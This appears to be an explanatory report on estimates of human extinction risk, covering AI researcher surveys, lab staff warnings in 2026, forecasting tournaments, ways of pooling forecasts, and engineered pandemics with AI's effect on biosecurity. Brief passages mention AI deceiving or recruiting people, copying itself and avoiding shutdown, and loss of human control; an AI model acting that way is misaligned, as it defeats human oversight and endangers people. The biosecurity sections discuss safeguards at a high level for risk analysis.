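In February 2026 a survey went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The median and mean are higher than the AI Impacts figures, even though this question had a deadline. However, it also covered every cause, so the estimates include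 risks other than AI. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent and expected disempowerment to be much more likely.

People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so we can't infer from the survey what AI researchers in general believe. Its respondents may also know the arguments better than anyone else. Selection and expertise would both raise the estimates, and we can't separate their effects using the survey.

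Selection can greatly raise a group's average estimate even when its members are not experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, answering a slightly altered version of the general AI Impacts question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The altered wording may have contributed, because it asked people to imagine that AI development went ahead unimpeded.

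### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, supported the warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

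Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, then told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. His answer sounds more like agreement with a figure already in the news than a separate calculation.

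Hubinger's 10 per cent is a far stronger claim than the median of the AI Impacts survey, because it counts only everyone dying, not disempowerment, and covers only the next ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, it implies a hazard rate of about 1.05 per cent a year, ten times the rate implied by 10 per cent over a century. The summary above the otherwise careful Los Angeles Times article changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which would shorten the period to a little over three years.

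Some laboratory staff gave higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate AI and the companies do not agree to slow down. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, in a statement quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

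Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 recordings when the Czech site SMARTmania described them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her salary.

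People inside these companies are worth listening to because they may have seen systems that the conference authors had not seen in December 2024. But a dozen people who chose to speak, many within days of one another, can't show what their colleagues think, and Coxon's account of private fears among executives is one person's report. A proper anonymous survey of laboratory staff would be more useful than another round of interviews.

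### A 10 per cent chance of something much smaller

Another 10 per cent figure appeared in the same debate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported Hinton's estimate and, a paragraph later, a finding from more than 270 experts that AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The second figure comes from a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and it concerns very different events from Hinton's estimate.

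The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts completed three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

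A single very costly cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anyone. Even a million deaths would be less than an eight-thousandth of the world's population, while the LEAP panel's threshold of 10 per cent would mean more than 800 million. The study does not estimate the risk of extinction, but it is useful for governments deciding which AI harms to prevent first. It found that cost-effective precautions would lower all 24 risks, although five would stay above 10 per cent.

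### Why some researchers put the risk near zero

Many people consider extinction from AI very unlikely, though they get less attention than those who warn of it. A quarter of the researchers in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey put the probability at 1 per cent or less. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' figure was near 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was roughly a tenth of that.

One reason is that many researchers regard AI as a tool whose dangers come from its users. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues was not worried about a rogue superintelligence but feared what people would do with much stupider systems. Another thought the real problem was the public's failure to see that current AI was just a set of statistical methods. Since those comments were made in the summer of 2024, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Arguments that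 rest on AI's lack of intelligence have therefore become harder to make, but the argument that the danger comes from users doesn't depend on how intelligent AI is.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a lethal virus designed on a computer would still be hard to make. Someone has to assemble it with every step in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin it. If that were easy, he argued, drug design would be easy too. This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI systems could make such a virus alone. It applies less to an AI that can recruit or deceive skilled people, the case that worries Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project.

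Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that predictions of doom are not. The prediction that everyone will be dead by 2036 would be disproved if anyone were alive after that date. Survival would not disprove an estimate of a 10 per cent chance, because a forecaster who gives that estimate also expects people to survive. But it would not prove that the risk had been near zero either. Khlaaf's objection is best taken as a case against stating any precise probability, low or high.

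AI researchers still disagreed a month after the warnings. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 of them by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another third found it somewhat plausible, and only 8 per cent found it not plausible at all. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and "major risk" could mean many things.

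### The public, and the models themselves

Public concern was high before the September warnings. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A week after Coxon's resignation, The Express Tribune reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The two polls worded their questions differently, so the gap between their results may not reflect the news.

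Neither result can be read as a probability, because people use "somewhat likely" differently. One person might use it for a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because that is alarmingly high for such an event, and another only for a chance above 50 per cent. The polls are better evidence of what voters would support. In an AI Policy Institute survey cited by NDTV, 83 per cent of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development.

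Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for human researchers in 2023. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 per cent of the models' answers.

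The agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence about the risk. Models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include reports of earlier surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Polling 241 models is more like reading 241 summaries of the same library than asking 241 experts. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models may be starting to use information about their own abilities, but the data can't distinguish this from differences in training. One way to find out would be to train a model without any published estimates and ask it the same question.

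The test does show that people who ask a chatbot this question are likely to get an answer near 10 per cent, with little indication that a quarter of AI researchers would say 1 per cent or less and another quarter would say 25 per cent or more.

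## How far the estimates can be relied on

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against a record of outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. If it rains on 40, the forecasts are poor. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the estimate.

Human survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which estimates were right. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 per cent. If someone initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right, survival should raise their confidence in the lower one from 50 per cent to only 50.7 per cent. Astral Codex Ten argues that the participants were clever enough to realise this, so they had little reason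 to adjust their answers to look good later. The evidence on the reliability of such forecasts is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from the same people's forecasts of nearer events.

### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned in 2022 to what then happened.

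| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

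The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

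Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule always predicts that humanity will survive, so its success here is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

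Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-run risks. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This could mean that people exaggerate when they can't soon be proved wrong, or that they expect the danger to arrive late.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so their extinction estimates may also be too low, but this explains only part of the gap between their estimates and the experts'. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would exist by 2070. According to Astral Codex Ten, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI then rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent, which is still only a third of the experts' figure.

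More recent forecasts have had the same fault. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

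*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of well-known forecasters, who mostly brought their dates for AGI forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. Ideally, nobody should be able to predict which way a forecaster will move next. If estimates closely follow the latest product releases, any single estimate depends partly on the month in which it was made.

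The tournament's next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from all causes and 2 per cent from AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These were lower than the earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and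 600,000.

People who consider something extremely unlikely may write 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage, because those are the smallest numbers they normally use. 1 in 50 looks enormous next to examples such as lightning and the presidency. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A cleaner experiment would show one group the rare events as percentages and another group only common events, such as dice rolls, in the "1 in X" form.

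The lower answers are no more believable than the higher ones. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million over a century, so a total of 1 in 15 million is too low even for someone who thinks that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons pose no danger. The public does not seem to hold a stable estimate of the probability of extinction that a survey could measure.

Experts and superforecasters would probably shift less, since they had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The organisers didn't run the test on them. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower their answers several hundredfold, so testing them is among the most useful experiments that nobody has yet reported.

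An awkward question can also mislead specialists. *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23 per cent as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. The institute reworded the result after readers pointed this out.

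### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament had spread its debates over dozens of questions. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median specialist.

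In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

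The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI control would not count.

Participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds), mainly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups will probably still disagree in 2030, whatever happens before then.

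The worried participants and the sceptics agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at around 90 per cent. They disagreed about how long it would then take to reach AI far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for such an AI, and how well societies would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

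The worried group saw a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, although these estimates are closer partly because they cover more kinds of disaster. In an economic model that stops in 2100, the two groups' estimates would differ by a factor of more than 160.

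This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Historical examples support both starting points, and no one has found a way to test which of them suits AI better.

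People new to the subject change their estimates much more readily. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, give a short talk and then answer questions. After about an hour, the audience's median estimate had risen from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. A public poll taken soon after a dramatic warning may therefore largely measure the effect of that warning.

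### Turning many forecasts into one

When forecasters' estimates do not converge, someone has to combine them. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 1 per cent, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 12.2 per cent.

A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

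$$O=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5}\approx 0.0102,\qquad p=\frac{O}{1+O}\approx 1.01\%$$

This is the geometric mean of odds. The choice of method greatly affects the expected loss calculated from the probability. The last column assumes a world population of eight billion.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 80 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.01% | 81 million |
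| Mean | 12.2% | 978 million |

The usual argument for the mean is that it follows from the rules of probability. If exactly one of the five forecasts is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of extinction is their mean. The median does not reflect how high the top two forecasts are, and would still be 1 per cent if they were 2 and 3 per cent instead of 10 and 50.

The objection to the mean is that one forecaster can dominate it. The 50 per cent forecast accounts for 82 per cent of the mean, and the mean of the other four is 2.8 per cent. Anyone who thinks the highest forecaster is a crank will reject giving all five forecasts equal weight. The geometric mean of odds is instead sensitive to very low forecasts. If the most optimistic forecaster changed their answer from 0.01 per cent to one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall from 1.01 to 0.10 per cent,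 while the ordinary mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out such answers before combining the rest.

Pooling by odds has a respectable record. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists a weighted version of it among the methods that draw wisdom from crowds. Pooling by odds makes most sense when forecasters read the same evidence with some random error, because the errors tend to cancel out. If they instead hold rival theories, one of which is right, the mean makes more sense. The eight weeks of argument in 2023 look more like a disagreement between theories, which favours using the mean in an expected-loss calculation, provided the analyst also shows how the result changes with the weights.

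Published figures are mostly medians. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, so multiplying the size of the loss by the median gives a little over half the result of using the mean.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some critics think no method of pooling can make such forecasts reliable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who forecast extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes them approvingly and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In Shendruk's view, averaging only turns many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud.

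The criticism is right about the missing data but too sweeping about averages. On the tournament questions that have resolved, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But taking the median can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share, and most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

The standard reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion either on ordinary health programmes, saving two million lives at $5,000 each, or on research that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the research would save more lives on average if the risk is above 0.25 per cent. A minister who chooses the health programmes without discussing probabilities is acting as though the risk were lower than that, or as though the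 research wouldn't work.

This reply shows that the minister's decision implies some probability, but not that the stated estimate is accurate. The minister might also be following a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. And the claim that a policy would cut the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the risk estimate itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about forecasts in general: an official who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a given policy would change it.

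Stating the estimates in words instead of numbers would not make them more reliable. In 1961 American military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who was responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. He later believed that the vague wording had contributed to the blunder, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. But expressing a guess as a number does not make it a better guess. When Barack Obama's advisers gave chances from 35 to 95 per cent that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, Obama wondered whether the figures disguised uncertainty.

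Sarma and colleagues, writing about when AGI will arrive rather than about extinction, suggest using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Some of the 2023 sceptics took a similar view of extinction. They thought a 1 per cent risk was already high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity. This reasoning may justify having a plan, but a finance ministry choosing between a $1 billion programme and a $100 billion one still needs probabilities. It can at least run the calculation at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent to see whether the choice changes.

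## Engineered pandemics as an extinction risk

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people and that smallpox killed about ten times as many in the 20th century alone. The plague of Justinian killed about 25 million people in the sixth century, over a tenth of the world's population at the time, but neither it nor the other two diseases came close to ending humanity.

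### Why natural pandemics leave survivors

A disease that kills very quickly gives its victims little time to infect others, so natural selection often disfavours strains that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious. People also differ genetically, and a few may resist a disease that kills their neighbours. Others live too far away to catch it, and governments can isolate the sick and develop treatments.

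The worst losses on record came when several European diseases reached Native American peoples who had no immunity to them. The Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent, but some people in both groups survived. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians. The one mammal that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat that lived only on Christmas Island.

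Deliberate design could remove some of these limits, because a designer doesn't have to favour the traits that evolution favours. Some known diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have infected more than 95 per cent of a population. No known disease combines extreme lethality, easy spread, resistance to treatment and worldwide reach, but a designed one might. It would still have to reach remote places, and it would evolve as it spread, possibly into something milder.

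### Many attacks, few deaths

Terrorists have used biological weapons repeatedly, with little effect. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), cited in the Australian Treasury lecture, found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. Followers of the guru Rajneesh caused 751 of the injuries by contaminating salad bars in Oregon in 1984. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the deaths. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* uses a broader definition and lists 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, but many of them involved ricin, a plant toxin that can't spread from person to person.

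Governments have done more harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which governments used or may have used biological weapons. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

The Treasury lecture concludes that terrorists killed so few people because they lacked the capability to kill more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fits this explanation well. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it wanted biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, but its repeated attempts achieved nothing on a large scale.

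Other attackers did not want mass death. The Oregon group hoped to keep voters away from a local election, and the sender of the 2001 letters told recipients to take an antibiotic. States had far more capability than any cult, but there is no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Such a weapon would kill its owners, though a government might still want one as a deterrent.

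Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) argue that limiting capability is the main way to stop terrorists, but that incentives matter just as much for states. An attempt to cause human extinction requires a group with both the skill and the desire to do it. Such groups have been rare so far, but we can't tell from the record whether they would stay rare if many more people had the skill.

### Three estimates of the risk

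Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways, and warned that each gives only a rough order of magnitude. They began with a 2008 Oxford conference survey, in which the median estimates were a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that an engineered one would. They treated these two figures as a range, although only the higher one refers to engineered pandemics.

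They based another estimate on laboratory research. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the chance that an accident in American research on especially dangerous pathogens would start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of such research takes place in other countries. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The lower end of the yearly risk is then

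$$0.00002\times 2\times 4\times \frac{1}{10{,}000}=1.6\times10^{-8}$$

and the upper end is 50 times higher. They call the one in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary and very conservative. Replacing it with one in 100 would multiply the result by 100.

The remaining estimate uses a power law, a fat-tailed pattern in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor. For terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, that factor is about three. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then

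$$(5\times10^{9})^{-0.5}\approx 0.000014$$

If there is one attack a year, and an attack on that scale has a one-in-ten chance of leading to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

The formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, so one attack a year is too high a rate. The 33 attacks recorded over 50 years killed nine people in total, so at most nine of them were deadly. Using that rate would cut the terrorism estimate to less than a fifth of its value. The formula also assumes that a pattern seen in small attacks holds for one that kills most of humanity, and nobody knows whether it does. On the other hand, the laboratory and power-law estimates both leave out future advances in biotechnology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of danger.

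### The cost of saving a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then asked whether prevention would be worth the money. Using World Bank figures, they estimated that it would cost about $250 billion to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. They assumed that this would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent but the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, because anyone designing a pathogen that could cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences.

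The cost per year of life saved is

$$\frac{C}{N\times L\times R}$$

where *C* is the cost of the programme, *N* the number of events expected in a century, *L* the years of life lost in each, and *R* the share of the risk that the programme removes. For extinction they set *L* at 10¹⁶ years, which is roughly ten billion people alive at any time for another 1.6 million years. At a 2 per cent risk per century, each year of life costs $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about 12 cents.

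| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | Discounted at 1% a year | Discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

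The highest risk estimate in the table is 12,500 times the lowest. Without discounting, this difference hardly affects the decision, because even $1,600 is a low price for a year of life. With discounting, the decision depends on which estimate is used, because rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 reasonable for a year of healthy life, and only the survey-based estimate puts the cost within that limit.

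The cost is inversely proportional to the risk, so at a 5 per cent discount rate the programme passes the $100,000 test if the risk is above about 0.03 per cent per century. The paper states a much higher threshold of one in 10,000 a year (about 1 per cent per century), which doesn't fit its own results.

By comparison, the programme would cost between $250,000 and $250 million per life-year if it prevented only attacks on the scale of past ones. Those figures leave out natural pandemics, which better health systems would also help to prevent. If the programme avoided a fifth of the deaths from one pandemic like that of 1918 each century, it would save 500 million years of life, at 50 years per life. Each year of life would cost $500 before discounting, so the case for this spending doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

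### How AI changes the risk

AI could give more people the skills to cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

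After o3's result, the institute surveyed another 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median for a similar question was again 0.3 per cent, rather than 1.5 per cent. The respondents also predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

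The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that only 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters' median estimate of the epidemic risk fell to 0.2 per cent when they learned this. The forecasters thought it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

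The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but today's are much more capable. How far the result still applies depends partly on why the novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually gained only by working in a laboratory, better written advice might not help much. But the research groups SecureBio and RAND analysed the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, a problem that better models could fix (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*).

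Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though success with explosives is only indirect evidence about work with living organisms.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it remains very uncertain how much AI raises the overall risk. Testing how much AI helps with real weapons could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers usually use harmless substitutes. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people faster.

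AI help for skilled people matters more for extinction risk than help for novices, since no known disease seems able to cause extinction. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

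Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. It had tested the model in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report from these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that it is unclear what score would have changed it.

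Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used the AI system Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. This alone doesn't show that any of them wanted a weapon.

The experts surveyed in 2025 thought that safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if, in the same scenario, AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

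Existing safeguards have gaps. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Governments have begun to respond. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

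### Could a disease kill everyone?

These forecasts concern epidemics that would leave almost all of humanity alive. The main objection to treating engineered pandemics as an extinction risk is that killing every isolated group is far harder than killing billions of people. To bring the population below 5,000, the threshold in the 2022 tournament, a disease would have to kill 99.99994 per cent of people. If it killed the same share of people worldwide as died among the Western Abenaki, 160 million would survive. Communities can also isolate themselves deliberately. American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by controlling its harbour, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

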